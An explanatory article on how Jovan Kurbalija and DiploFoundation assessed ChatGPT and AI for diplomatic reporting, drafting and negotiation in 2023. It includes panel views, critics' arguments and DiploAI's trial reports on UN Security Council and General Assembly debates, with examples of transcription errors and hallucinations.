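# Jovan Kurbalija on ChatGPT and diplomacy in 2023

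## Kurbalija's work before ChatGPT and his first reaction, to January 2023

Jovan Kurbalija is a former diplomat who directs DiploFoundation (Diplo), a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent prose on request. Diplomats spend much of their time reading and writing, so people immediately asked what such a program could do for them. During 2023 Kurbalija wrote and spoke about which parts of diplomats' work it could take on, where they could not trust it and what they would have to learn. Diplo also tried its own AI system on United Nations debates.

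In *History of Diplomacy and Technology*, Kurbalija (2025) recalls writing a master's thesis in Malta in 1991 on AI in diplomacy and international law, while his native Yugoslavia was falling apart. He also remembers senior colleagues who were sceptical of email and databases. In 1992 he set up a unit on information technology and diplomacy at Malta's Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies. The unit became DiploFoundation in 2002, according to the author's note in his *An Introduction to Internet Governance*. His CircleID author profile, *Jovan Kurbalija*, mentions that he has also built software for diplomats, including databases and online courses.

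Kurbalija also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, which the Swiss foreign ministry and the Swiss communications office launched as a neutral place to discuss digital policy. His biography, Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*, lists several United Nations posts, the latest as co-director of the secretariat of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in 2018 and 2019. In an interview from about that time, available in rough translation as BIDD's *Jovan Kurbalija (55) is the Ambassador of the Internet*, he worried about algorithms that choose people's cars, holidays and spouses. He wanted humans to keep some decisions even where a machine would decide better, and spoke of a "right to imperfection".

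Language was an early theme at Diplo. In 2001 Kurbalija and Hannah Slavik edited *Language and Diplomacy*, a volume of papers from two conferences in Malta. In it, Callus and Borg (2001) used the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations as their case study in *Deconstruction and the undoing of diplomacy*, and Dražen Pehar wrote about the use of ambiguities in peace agreements.

### How a language model produces text

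ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict likely next words. It is a form of generative AI, which *Diplomacy in the Age of Generative AI* (Bano, Chaudhri and Zowghi, 2023) defines as the branch of AI that can generate new text, images, audio or video resembling what people make.

In training, the program predicts the next word in a passage, compares its prediction with the real word, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the real word slightly more likely next time. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, it calculates a probability for every word or fragment that might follow the text so far, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats the process. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on sample answers and human ratings so that it would reply to a question instead of merely continuing it.

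Nothing in that loop checks a sentence against the facts. Many sentences are true because the training text repeats the same facts many times. If a user asks for the number of the Security Council's November 2002 resolution on Iraq, the model is very likely to answer "1441". If the user asks about an obscure resolution, the model may still give a number in the right format, in an equally confident sentence, because the training text contains thousands of such numbers but hardly ever mentions the correct one. A fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no source is called a hallucination. In 2023, a US court fined a law firm over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Later systems can search documents before they answer, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

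### What diplomats do with texts

States have to read and write a great deal. Carnegie Council's *Large Language Models (LLMs) & Diplomacy* lists resolutions, memoranda, communiqués, chairpersons' reports and transcripts, among other documents, and the Council expects some states to be strongly tempted to hand such work to language models. Kurbalija likes to begin the history of diplomacy with writing. In the UN Library & Archives Geneva podcast *Diplomacy and technology*, he tells the Sumerian story of Enmerkar, who invents writing on clay because his messenger has too many messages to remember.

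Diplomatic reporting means the accounts and analyses of meetings and events that diplomats send to their own ministry. Because readers at the ministry were not there, a useful report covers what a delegation said, what it avoided saying, and what each means for the diplomat's country.

Negotiation of a resolution or agreement starts from a zero draft, the first version of the text. Delegations then propose to add, delete or replace words. Whoever writes the zero draft has a good deal of influence over what the others argue about.

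When negotiators cannot agree but still want a text, they may use constructive ambiguity, wording they leave open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. According to the Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking*, each side can usually sign without departing from its original position. *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021) studies the practice in Security Council resolutions on the use of force, and resolution 1441 is among its main cases. That resolution warned Iraq of "serious consequences". The United States and Britain relied on it when they went to war in 2003, while France and Russia held that force required a further Council decision.

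A machine that writes clear summaries can undermine this last habit. When it puts such a paragraph into plainer words, it can easily reduce it to one of the readings, which the negotiators took care to avoid.

### Höne on GPT-3 in 2020

Diplo had considered GPT-3, a direct forerunner of ChatGPT, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released a test version of the language model in June 2020. That September, Katharina Höne, Diplo's Director of Research until July 2023, published *GPT-3 for diplomacy?*, an article on what it might mean for diplomats. She distinguished augmentation, in which a machine takes over parts of a task, from automation, in which it takes over the whole process with hardly any human intervention.

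Höne thought AI would probably augment diplomats' work. A legal technology company was already using GPT-3 to search documents, developers had tested similar tools for international trade law, and programs that quickly summarise long texts might eventually help diplomats. She was less sure how much efficiency matters in diplomacy. She wrote that faster preparation can help a small or developing state keep up with larger ones, but that nobody can measure success in a negotiation by time saved, and speed "does not win you the overall 'battle'".

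Höne used a speech at the UN General Assembly as her example of automation. She thought that GPT-3, given a speech by Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, would very likely produce something that sounded like Ardern. But she expected that the result would probably lack overall coherence, well-chosen examples and references to the historic moments that matter for the occasion. It would also lack a sense of how a speech should reflect relations between countries, often only by implication. This was because the model maps relationships between words and predicts the next one without understanding what they mean. She pointed to an article that *The Guardian* had published as GPT-3's work, for which journalists had selected and rearranged passages. Another writer in the same newspaper suggested that 90% of the generated text had been discarded before editing began.

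Höne acknowledged that Diplo had not been able to test GPT-3, so these are informed expectations, not results. She doubted that more text and computing power would teach such a model to keep a whole text "in mind", and thought a different approach was necessary. That expectation now looks wrong, because ChatGPT and its successors came largely from scaling up next-word prediction, with extra training on top, and they can keep a long document coherent. Her doubt about the unspoken side of a speech has better grounds, since much of what a ministry knows about its relations with another country is not in any public text or in the instructions a user types.

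Diplo's alternative at the time was a Speech Generator for diplomats who work on cybersecurity and digital policy. The user chose a position on each of several topics. Separate small algorithms then found key phrases, recommended paragraphs and summarised them. The developer, Jovan Njegic, wanted to imitate a speechwriter's reasoning and "not the results of the writing process". A user who disliked the outcome could go back and change a step, which GPT-3 did not offer. Höne presented the tool as an illustration and did not claim it was ready for use.

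### The January 2023 predictions

Kurbalija has published forecasts on digital policy every January since 2011. The 2023 forecasts came out about six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, in versions that differ in relevant ways. Diplo's *2023 predictions* (2023) introduces the collective version and is signed "Jovan and DiploTeam". The full text of that version is *12 digital governance and diplomacy trends of 2023*, on Digital Watch, the policy site that Diplo runs. Kurbalija alone signed a shorter article of 10 January, CircleID's *Digital Governance in 2023* (2023). Two days later he moderated a public webinar on the forecasts, which MacFie's *WEBCAST JAN 12* (2023) announced.

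The collective text has one sentence about ChatGPT, which says that it had "attracted a lot of attention" with new possibilities for generating texts and images, although it produced only text at that point. In the rest of the technology chapter, the team described an industry that was slowing down. They wrote that 2023 would not start with a "next big thing", as 2022 had with Web 3.0, a promised network that would combine AI with blockchain (the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies) and the metaverse (a set of shared virtual worlds). Of these, only AI had kept its momentum. Meta had first hoped for 500,000 monthly users on its metaverse platform and had fewer than 200,000. Cryptocurrencies had crashed, and quantum computing was probably heading for a "winter" of low investment. The team expected technological development to slow down in 2023 and thought this made it a good time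 to discuss how to govern it.

They also argued that AI now had to move into productive use, which would take "less technology and more organisational and management changes". They had in mind the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle, in which excitement about an invention peaks, gives way to disappointment and finally settles into ordinary usefulness. On this view, an organisation had more to gain from rearranging work between people and machines than from waiting for a better machine.

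The article that Kurbalija signed alone contains neither that sentence nor the name ChatGPT. He singled out AI's "steady momentum" as the one major exception to fading enthusiasm, and thought it might skip the disappointment. Otherwise he foresaw "a quiet year in technological developments". The consumer electronics show in Las Vegas had offered bigger and smaller screens, and a possible recession would leave less money for new inventions. His forecast on the future of work is the most telling in hindsight, because it doesn't mention software that drafts text. It covers office routines and diplomatic negotiations, and is entirely about mixing online with face-to-face meetings, with some help from virtual reality. A month later, the short version in Digital Watch's *2023 predictions* (2023) still didn't mention ChatGPT.

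Kurbalija had already mentioned ChatGPT in *Digital governance in International Geneva in 2023*, which he wrote with Borg Psaila around the time of the Davos meeting in January. They gave "content generators like ChatGPT" as the latest technology to raise ethical questions, and expected more debate at the UN Human Rights Council. They also wrote that AI was challenging human autonomy and making human creativity obsolete. They were concerned with values and the bodies that discuss them. In the following weeks, Kurbalija considered which reporting and drafting AI could take over.

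Many specialists were as slow to react. In *AI and digital ethics in 2023*, Tarran (2023) found only two mentions of ChatGPT in his notes from a British summit on digital ethics in December 2022. But three days before Kurbalija's article, a writer in The Spectator's *Power play* (2023) took AI's success at the board game Diplomacy as a sign that machines might soon help diplomats to draft communiqués and analyse intelligence briefings.

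### How the forecasts fared

The forecast of a quiet year was wrong. The next big thing, ChatGPT, was already out when the forecasters wrote. It had 100 million users nine weeks after its launch, according to The Ringer (2023), or about three weeks after Kurbalija's article. OpenAI followed with the more capable GPT-4 in March. When the IEEE Computer Society graded its own technology predictions for 2023, it also found that the unusually high growth of generative AI was among the biggest differences between forecast and outcome. Diplo's review of the year, Digital Watch's *2023 Recap of AI developments*, treats ChatGPT as part of a new phase of AI but keeps "Less hype, more impact" as the heading for technology.

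The forecast was half right about money. Technology companies did lay off tens of thousands of people in 2023, but, as The Ringer also noted, they were convinced that generative AI had made them able to shape the future again. The metaverse faded as predicted, which WRAL TechWire also observed at the end of the year.

The team's predictions about governance were more accurate. They had expected it to speed up for the first time in decades, and Kurbalija saw a good chance that the European Union would adopt its AI Act in early 2024. Digital Watch's timeline of the year's main AI events includes a G7 process on AI, a Chinese governance initiative, the Bletchley Declaration from a safety summit in Britain and, in December, a political deal on the AI Act, which was formally adopted in spring 2024. The Internet Governance Project's *Here's Why 2023 Wasn't a Happy New Year* (2023) also confirms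 the pace, in a complaint that UN agencies, the EU, Washington and Beijing all rushed to regulate AI on faulty premises.

The forecasters had not foreseen what drove the rush. They believed that general arguments about ethics would give way to practical matters such as AI in education, and Kurbalija expected an end to the "inflation of declarations". Instead, a petition in March called for a six-month pause in AI research, governments took up the risk of human extinction, and more declarations came out. The slowdown that was supposed to give regulators time to think never came, so they had to work on the technology while it was changing.

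The claim about organisational change is harder to judge. As a forecast that technology would matter less, it was wrong, because the models kept improving and each improvement widened the range of tasks worth handing over. It holds up better as advice to a foreign ministry. Even with a stronger model, a ministry must decide who checks a machine's draft before it reaches the minister and which papers staff may feed into it. In January 2024, Kurbalija described 2023 as a year of great excitement that turned, towards its end, into questions about AI's real impact. That fits the idea that use lags behind invention, but the evidence is thin. The source, Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024), was produced by DiploAI, Diplo's own system for transcribing and summarising meetings, and contains errors such as "Charge EPT" for ChatGPT.

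## Early 2023: which reporting and drafting AI could take over

Diplo scheduled sessions in Geneva for 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, on whether AI can draft peace treaties and whether it can report from diplomatic meetings. Its staff treated a meeting report as a mixture of data that fits into a database (the participants, agenda and policy context) and a transcript that does not.

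Diplo returned to the subject in its first WebDebate of 2023, "Will AI take over diplomatic reporting?", which more than 200 people joined. Höne (2023) called her summary, *Will AI take over diplomatic reporting*, the "human" one because Diplo's AI team had produced another by machine while the speakers were still talking. By the March issue of Digital Watch's monthly newsletter, *AI-powered search engines* (2023), Diplo had also held a debate on AI in negotiations.

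Kurbalija opened the debate by describing diplomacy as a machine with reporting at its core. As historical evidence, he cited the Amarna archive of clay letters from ancient Egypt, the missions of the Renaissance, and the first foreign ministry, which Cardinal Richelieu built around a diplomatic archive in 17th-century France. Diplomats still spend much of their time on reports. Kurbalija argued that AI cannot do some of this work, and that finding out which parts it can do is crucial for the profession and for how it trains people.

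Kurbalija's mention of Richelieu's archive points to a risk in automating reports. A ministry keeps a diplomatic report long after the minister has read it. If nobody notices a mistake in a machine's summary, a diplomat preparing for talks ten years later may rely on the error.

In Höne's account, Kurbalija posed the question, and three practitioners proposed which reporting and drafting AI could take over. Umej Bhatia headed Singapore's mission to Geneva and Vienna, Irena Zubcevic advised Croatia's mission to the UN in New York, and Liz Galvez was a former senior British diplomat who taught at Diplo. They spoke from experience and had no test results.

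### Set speeches and media round-ups

All three found some work they would gladly hand over. Galvez's example was the general debate of the UN General Assembly, where countries take turns giving speeches. An official verbatim record exists, but diplomats still write a shorter version for their own ministry, noting who said what and when. She called this tedious because the speeches are repetitive, run over time and very rarely contain anything a government has not signalled in advance. Bhatia agreed that national statements at multilateral meetings mostly restate known positions. He thought AI could record, transcribe and summarise them, which would save small missions a lot of time. A diplomat would then check for errors, mistranslations, double meanings and the implications of particular phrases.

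That last check is harder than it sounds, because people read such a report for the rare new phrase. In *'I can be a bastard too'*, Giles Strachan, a former British civil servant, and Ilan Manor, a scholar of digital diplomacy, write that when Israel is "very concerned" about activity in the Gaza Strip, business is as usual, but when it is "deeply concerned", airstrikes are on their way. Summarizing either statement as "Israel expressed concern" would be accurate but useless. Software is very good, however, at comparing this year's speech with last year's and marking every changed word. For set speeches, a ministry might gain more from that than from a summary, and its diplomats could spend their time on what the changes mean.

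Galvez also named the monthly political or economic round-up, which an embassy compiles from newspapers and other public material, as work AI could take over. According to the Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence in Diplomacy* (2023), the public diplomacy section of the US embassy in Guinea had already started drafting its daily media summaries with ChatGPT in late 2022, within weeks of its release. Internationale Politik Quarterly also counted news monitoring and reports home among the repetitive tasks that fill junior diplomats' days, and said AI could already do much of this in a fraction of the time.

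Galvez did not see how a tool would establish whether its sources were true, or what it would do when they contradicted each other, and her reservation still applies. If a state newspaper reports 200 people at a demonstration and an opposition site reports 20,000, a summariser can print both figures, pick one or write "a demonstration took place". Embassy officers are better placed to judge the figures, because they know which outlet has lied before and may have seen the crowd themselves.

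### Talking points and development reviews

For bilateral work, Bhatia wanted more modest help. AI could polish talking points, remind a diplomat what the two sides had said before, and suggest other ways to phrase a request. Manor went a bit further in *ChatGPT and the Threat to Diplomacy*, an opinion piece for E-International Relations. He imagined a Western diplomat asking ChatGPT for all Russian statements on the future of the Donbas before meeting Russian counterparts, and an EU diplomat doing the same with British statements on Brexit.

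Secrecy limits the use of AI for talking points, which reveal what a government wants and often what it would settle for. A set speech is public, so a ministry loses nothing by giving it to an American company's chatbot. The Washington International Diplomatic Academy suggested that staff begin drafts with AI at the unclassified level and move them to classified systems later, and it expected controlled versions of the tools soon. This approach works for a background note on fisheries but doesn't help much with a paper that is confidential from the first line. In early 2023, a careful ministry therefore mostly couldn't use the bilateral help that Bhatia described, even though the model could have written the text.

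At the UN, Zubcevic had been responsible for voluntary national reviews, in which governments report their progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health, climate and other matters. The goals affect each other, which ministries miss when they work separately. She thought AI could search and combine databases, show trends and help governments understand how a policy in one sector affects others. She did not trust it to interpret the trends meaningfully, decide on trade-offs between sectors or correct a country's course. If a fertiliser subsidy raises harvests and pollutes rivers, AI can chart both effects, but a government has to decide how much pollution to accept for the extra food and answer for that decision.

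When asked whether AI can do better than people, Zubcevic answered, "It depends." She also cared more than the others about who would have the tools. Developing countries often lack staff for these reviews and could gain the most, but only if the software is easy to use and free or cheap.

### Analysis and private contacts

The speakers were firmest that AI could not take over analytical reports, which tell a minister what an event means and what to do about it. Galvez could not see "any circumstances" in which AI would produce them. Bhatia accepted using it for background research and data collection, but warned that its texts "can mimic authority without any substance".

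Galvez gave two reasons, which have not held up equally well. One was access. Diplomats draw on what they observe, on contacts who trust them and on conversations off the record. A language model has no contacts, and an official confides in an ambassador over lunch because the two have known each other for years. A program can turn the diplomat's notes into a report, but a person still has to attend the lunch.

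Her other reason was political judgement, such as saying what should happen next or how an event affects the national interest. This reason is less secure because today's models, given the right documents, can write a competent page on either question. Some ministries have begun to use them for related tasks. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) lists drafting speeches and analysing raw video from Security Council debates among AI's current uses. In June 2026 Business Standard described an AI "second brain" belonging to Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, that could draft briefs and combine country reports. Galvez's point now holds mainly for responsibility, since a government can question, promote or recall ambassadors depending on the advice they gave.

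Bhatia gave AI a supporting role in every kind of work and kept a person involved in each, an approach he called "diplomats in the loop". Galvez separated factual from analytical reports and would have let machines do most of the factual ones. Under Galvez's scheme, a mission would need fewer people to write up speeches, while Bhatia's would require someone who knows the subject to read every machine draft.

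It also requires this person to catch the mistakes. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* cites a test in which popular AI tools failed to give accurate citations 60% of the time on average, and Grok 3, a model from early 2025, failed 94% of the time. Newer systems do better, but fp21 also points out that people without the expertise and routines to detect errors may not notice them. A reader who has found nothing wrong in fifty reports will probably read the next one less carefully.

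The panel expected AI to free diplomats' time for work only they can do, and expected them to need new skills. Kurbalija also made the point about skills on 10 March, in an episode of United Nations Library & Archives Geneva's *The Rise of Digital Diplomacy* (2023). According to a later post on eTrade for all, probably also his, AI will do much of the repetitive paperwork, and diplomats will concentrate on engaging with people, listening and solving problems. This is plausible for someone with twenty years in the service, but young diplomats have traditionally written the dull reports, which is partly how they learn to notice the one new sentence in a speech. The Carnegie Council discussed this worry as "skill fade" in workshops that began in November 2023. A ministry could keep some of the tedious work for trainees, as flight schools still teach people to fly without the autopilot, but it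 would have to give up part of the saving.

### Zero drafts by machine

The discussion turned from reports to negotiation when an audience member asked whether AI could help draft resolutions. The speakers agreed that it could help write the zero draft. They thought an AI draft might be good enough that delegations would have only a few words or phrases left to argue about. When tired negotiators are stuck on a phrase, AI could suggest other wordings. It could also find related resolutions and list countries' past positions.

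The speakers said the parties would have to trust the tool, which meant reassuring them that its algorithms did not favour anyone. They also suggested that it might have to learn from failed resolutions as well as successful ones. A model trained only on adopted texts has no examples of the wording that made a delegation walk out. Failed drafts would supply some, but the text of a vetoed resolution rarely shows which phrase, if any, caused the veto. The model would also need the speeches in which states explain their votes, and even those would not cover the many drafts abandoned in private before a vote.

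There is some evidence that AI could take over drafting. *AI shows promise as a tool for diplomacy*, published in Comment Central, describes tests in which GPT-4 wrote a cooperation charter for the Arab Gulf states, Iran and Iraq. The researchers found the human version more creative and GPT-4's more detailed and comprehensive, and they got a high-quality text by combining them. A memorandum on nuclear cooperation had similar results and, in their judgement, met diplomatic standards. They also had the model draft resolutions for the Human Rights Council and found it efficient. These tests assessed only the quality of the documents, not whether Iranian or Saudi delegations would accept the charter.

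Much of a resolution recalls earlier resolutions in standard language, which experienced drafters write quickly. Negotiations run until four in the morning over the few disputed words, so the hope that only a few words would remain is less impressive than it sounds.

Trust also depends on who runs the tool. If a machine writes the zero draft, the first author's influence passes to whoever chooses the model, writes its instructions and selects its training texts. A model trained on decades of UN documents will tend to propose language that states have accepted before. This helps agreement, but it favours countries that were influential when those documents were written over countries that want to change them. One idea from the debate was that the UN or another international organisation could offer drafting and reporting tools as a service, which would at least give delegations somewhere to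 take complaints.

### How a fluent rewrite can destroy an agreement

The panel left ambiguities to diplomats. Resolution 242, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, illustrates why. In the war that June, Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. The English text calls for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" or "all" before "territories". Israel has argued that this wording allows it to keep some of the land within negotiated borders. The French text, which is also official, says "des territoires occupés", which is naturally read as "from the occupied territories". Arab states have relied on the French text, and on the preamble's rejection of the acquisition of territory by war, to demand withdrawal from everything Israel captured.

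Suppose a diplomat asks a language model to put the English clause into plain words. The model would probably write, "The Council called on Israel to withdraw from the territories it occupied in 1967." This is better English than the original, and "the" is a very probable next word at that point because many newspaper articles refer to "the occupied territories". But adding "the" decides the dispute in favour of the Arab states, while "some of the territories" would decide it in favour of Israel. A human or machine translating into French from the English text alone also has to choose, because French grammar makes it hard to omit the article without taking a side.

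A safe report would quote the clause word for word, in both languages, and add that the parties disagree about its extent. A good model today would probably do this for Resolution 242 without being told, because its training data includes more than half a century of legal argument about the missing definite article. There is no such record for a phrase that two delegations settled on last night. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a vague phrase is a deliberate compromise or careless drafting, so someone who was in the room has to tell the model which words to leave alone.

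Writing an ambiguous zero draft would require the same knowledge. A model can easily produce vague sentences, but the negotiators in 1967 needed vague wording that each side could defend at home.

### The critics of ChatGPT in diplomacy

Strachan and Manor thought the problem with meaning went deeper than single clauses. Their title comes from a story about General Sir Gerard Templer, who told the people of a Malayan village in 1952 that they were all bastards, and that he could be one too. His interpreter told them that none of their parents were married, and neither were the general's. The interpreter translated the word's dictionary meaning but failed to convey the threat. Strachan and Manor compare ChatGPT to the interpreter because it learned from public text, while they think the most important diplomacy happens in private. Russian diplomats might deny in public that their troops were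 in Crimea but be far more open about it in negotiations. A model in 2010 would have described America's deep esteem for Saudi Arabia's rulers, although the American cables that WikiLeaks published were blunter.

This is a good argument against asking a public chatbot what a government really thinks. But the two authors overstate it when they write that a model with only public data will "never" offer significant insight into diplomats' words. Their example of Israeli concern shows a pattern anyone can look for by comparing published statements with later events.

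Their second objection was bias. Online text over-represents rich and English-speaking countries, and within a shared language it favours the biggest country. A Portuguese diplomat will therefore get Brazil's views more readily than Portugal's, and one from Timor-Leste is even worse off. As evidence, they note that the Swedish Wikipedia has twice as many articles as the Mandarin one. This is a poor measure because a program wrote a large share of the Swedish articles, but the point about Portuguese doesn't depend on it.

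Manor's article is mostly about what the public would learn from ChatGPT. He feared that it would give people false versions of events, such as one in which Russia never bombed Syria, and he found that it would write a fictional 1942 radio address by Goebbels. When he asked for ten bad things about visiting France, the answers included queues and high prices, while those for Nigeria included violence and corruption. These are single examples from one early version, and some of his complaints concern reputation more than truth. For example, he objected on Poland's behalf that ChatGPT said the country owed reparations to Jews who lost property in the Second World War. In a post for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, he proposed rules requiring chatbots to list their sources with every answer and label possible bias. Many systems now give sources, but the test that fp21 cites shows that a source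 can be wrong too.

Manor urged diplomats to experiment with the technology and report any risks they found to the companies. He and Strachan proposed that foreign ministries build private models and train them on decades of cables and secret analyses. Such a model might learn, for instance, which public phrases in a trade dispute usually come before a concession.

Kurbalija was pursuing a similar idea, which he calls bottom-up AI and which communities and small states build from their own knowledge. He spoke about it at a UN internet forum in October, where he also presented Diplo's combination of human and artificial intelligence for reporting, according to the machine-made session report, Digital Watch's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023). He wanted to give control to those who have little, whereas Strachan and Manor promised an advantage to the first ministry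 with its own model, which would probably be a rich one with a huge archive. Both plans have the same problem with bias. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 and has few cables to train on, so its ministry would have to start from a general model already trained on the lopsided internet.

Another doubt is that AI may draw money and attention away from where diplomacy needs them more. In March, Moore (2023) wrote in *How AI Could Revolutionize Diplomacy* that diplomatic methods "remain stuck in the 19th century" and that new technologies would offer tools for peacemaking, with the war in Ukraine as his opening example. One can object that talks on such a war fail because the sides want incompatible things, which faster summaries don't change.

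This objection applies less to Kurbalija than to Moore, because Kurbalija asked which part of a diplomat's paperwork a machine could do and did not promise that it would bring peace. On 30 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, he published an opinion article in Geneva Solutions, a news site. Jefford (2023) told the site's newsletter readers that the article argued for compromise, a diplomatic tool that Kurbalija thought Geneva should champion while conflicts and technological advances collide.

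## Summer and autumn 2023: AI reports on United Nations debates

From May to October 2023, Diplo tried its AI system, DiploAI, on United Nations debates. Official records or captions exist for some of these meetings, so anyone can check parts of DiploAI's output against them.

### From a recording to a report

In Digital Watch's *The UN Security Council session on AI for peace and security* (2023), Diplo describes the system, which it calls DiploGPT there, as a combination of speech recognition, information retrieval, text generation and computer-generated speech. Some of the programs are Diplo's own and others are open source. In an October session at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto, an annual UN meeting for governments, companies and civil society, Kurbalija explained how the programs work together. The IGF's live captions of the session are rough and render ChatGPT as "try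 GDP".

First, a speech recognition program takes the recording in short segments and calculates which words were most probably spoken. Diplo's team in Belgrade adapted this step to specialist terms, which a general program often gets wrong.

A language model then uses the transcript to summarise each speaker's remarks and the meeting as a whole. Diplo had many years of its own human-written reports on the IGF and used them to train the system, as examples of how a person reduces a long session to a page or two.

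Retrieval lets a reader ask questions about the transcript. In the usual method, software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the question and picks the closest passages. It can therefore match a question about climate change to a speech about rising seas that never uses the word "climate". The language model receives the question and these passages and writes an answer from them. The reader sees which speeches it used.

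The last component is the knowledge graph, a map that links speakers who argue along similar lines. Kurbalija said it shows "proximity of thinking". In his example from a Security Council session, Bangladesh and Slovakia were close on climate change and digital commerce, a pair few diplomats would have thought to compare. He also wanted the system to send alerts, so that a country with three diplomats in Geneva (the captions have "Gibault", probably Djibouti) would learn that a meeting it could not attend had just touched on its maritime security. A link on the map is a good reason to read two speeches side by side, but it can't establish that two governments agree, because opponents in a negotiation often use the same vocabulary.

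Transcription was the least original part of this. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, had its own system, which produced transcripts and translations within a couple of hours. According to *Developing automatic verbatim transcripts for international multilingual meetings* (2023), the system had replaced manual verbatim reports for most WIPO meetings after a one-year pilot, and WIPO used it even for confidential ones. UN Geneva was testing WIPO's technology in 2023 and gave delegates the transcripts without human correction. Diplo's own contribution was the summaries, answers and maps it built on top of the transcripts.

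### Margin notes as training material

Diplo has taught online for about twenty years with a method that Kurbalija designed around his own habit of highlighting passages and writing comments beside them. In Kyoto he demonstrated this with an invented example, an article on the Middle East. He would mark an argument and ask Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's Director of Knowledge, what she thought. She would reply in the margin, and their notes would show what two specialists found important and why.

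A general chatbot processes every paragraph of that article alike, but DiploAI also has the notes, so it can give more weight to a paragraph that people argued over. Companies such as OpenAI pay annotators to label text and pictures, and Kurbalija mentioned such workers in Kenya. Diplo gets its labels as a by-product of teaching and research. He argued that the supply of text is limited, that quality will matter more, and that a small amount of very good data is enough to create AI.

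This is partly right. A few thousand good examples can change what an existing model emphasizes and how it writes, but they aren't enough to train a language model from scratch, so Diplo still needed large models that others had trained. The notes also record judgements about what is important, which helps in choosing what to include in a summary, but they do much less to prevent the model from misstating a speaker's position.

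### The Security Council in May and July

Switzerland held the Security Council's presidency in May 2023 and organised a debate on trust and lasting peace on 3 May. Diplo's AI report on the debate existed within sixteen days, though perhaps not on the day itself. *Letter dated 19 May 2023 from the Permanent Representative of Switzerland* (Baeriswyl, 2023) conveyed an informal Swiss summary of the debate to the Secretary-General and listed "automatic reporting" by AI as an additional resource, with a link to a Diplo website. The Swiss summary groups proposals by theme and doesn't name the countries behind them. DiploAI's later reports sort nearly everything by speaker, which is more useful to a ministry that wants to know who proposed what.

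On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, chaired by Britain. Diplo published an AI-generated report, left the spelling mistakes in, and warned that it could not guarantee accuracy. In 2024 it published a fuller report on the same debate, Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, for a Swiss project. This report includes a machine transcript of the speeches. Most of the transcript of Secretary-General António Guterres's speech matches the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), quite closely, with some funny exceptions.

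| Official record | Machine transcript |
|---|---|
| lethal autonomous weapons systems | "Lethal Autonomous Women's Systems" |
| prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems | "prohibit little or most weapons systems" |
| unforeseen consequences | "enforcing consequences" |
| banish hunger | "banish anger" |

A reader will notice most of these errors, but another is more dangerous because it is in good English. Guterres supported a new UN body that would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks and run agreed monitoring systems. In the transcript, the body's goal is to ensure that "the United States and the rest of the world" are ready for "the challenges of climate change". Nothing like this is in the official record. Many modern speech recognisers are partly language models and use the preceding words as well as the sound. When the sound is unclear, they can produce a plausible continuation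 instead, which probably happened here.

Guterres also gave part of his speech in French, and the machine transcribed the English interpretation. Where he switched back to English, the transcript is missing the end of one sentence and the beginning of the next, so a task he had in mind for future governance appears as the task of a series of UN conferences on AI.

The summaries are better than the transcript. In the answers to readers' likely questions, Guterres speaks of lethal autonomous weapons systems, and the new body's purpose is to govern AI. The language model evidently replaced the garbled phrases with the usual ones. But it may also replace the rare new phrase that a speaker has chosen on purpose.

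### Twenty-five students and five AI advisers

That summer, Teleanu taught a course with the College of Europe in which 25 students spent about ten days negotiating a Global Digital Compact. The compact was a planned UN agreement on digital cooperation, which states adopted in September 2024. The students formed five teams. Some represented countries, including China, the United States and Brazil, and others represented civil society or the technical community.

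Many of the students knew little about the subject, so Diplo's team in Belgrade built an AI adviser for each student team and loaded it with documents on internet governance and digital policy, and with the proposals that governments and organisations had submitted for the real compact. Brazil's team could ask its adviser what Brazil had said and prepare its arguments from the answers. Teleanu also wanted the students to find out what the advisers did badly.

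By her account, students said in the closing discussion that the advisers had helped them refine their language, negotiate better and learn new things about their own country or group. They had also concluded that they could not simply rely on the answers and had to assess them themselves. Teleanu explained that the technology sometimes hallucinates. Kurbalija added that students had called some answers good and others stupid.

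Both presented the course as an alternative to banning ChatGPT, as some schools and universities had done. Kurbalija thought bans were hopeless because software for detecting machine-written essays didn't work. He compared a good AI adviser to the few professors he still remembered, who had answered his questions and provoked him with stupid questions of their own. The evidence for the course's value comes only from its teachers. No comparison group negotiated without AI advisers, so nobody knows whether the 25 students learned more or wrote a better compact than they would have with a reading list.

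The exercise also had a limit for real delegations. Brazil's public submission gives an AI adviser the country's opening position, but a negotiator mostly needs to know what Brazil would accept in the end. Teleanu suggested in Kyoto that foreign ministries could build such systems on their own policy papers, which would supply some of the missing information. She would use the results as a starting point, not to decide a country's position. Diplo has continued to use the format. *How to train diplomats for the AI era?* lists simulated negotiations of the compact for students, diplomats and other professionals, and a late 2024 course in which 40 participants built simple AI applications.

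### The General Assembly in September

Diplo divided its reporting on the general debate of the UN General Assembly, held from 19 to 26 September, between people and AI. DiploAI alone wrote the overall report. It also drafted the analysis of AI and digital policy, which Diplo's experts refined and extended. Staff wrote the summary of the first day, which Diplo labelled "generated by humans".

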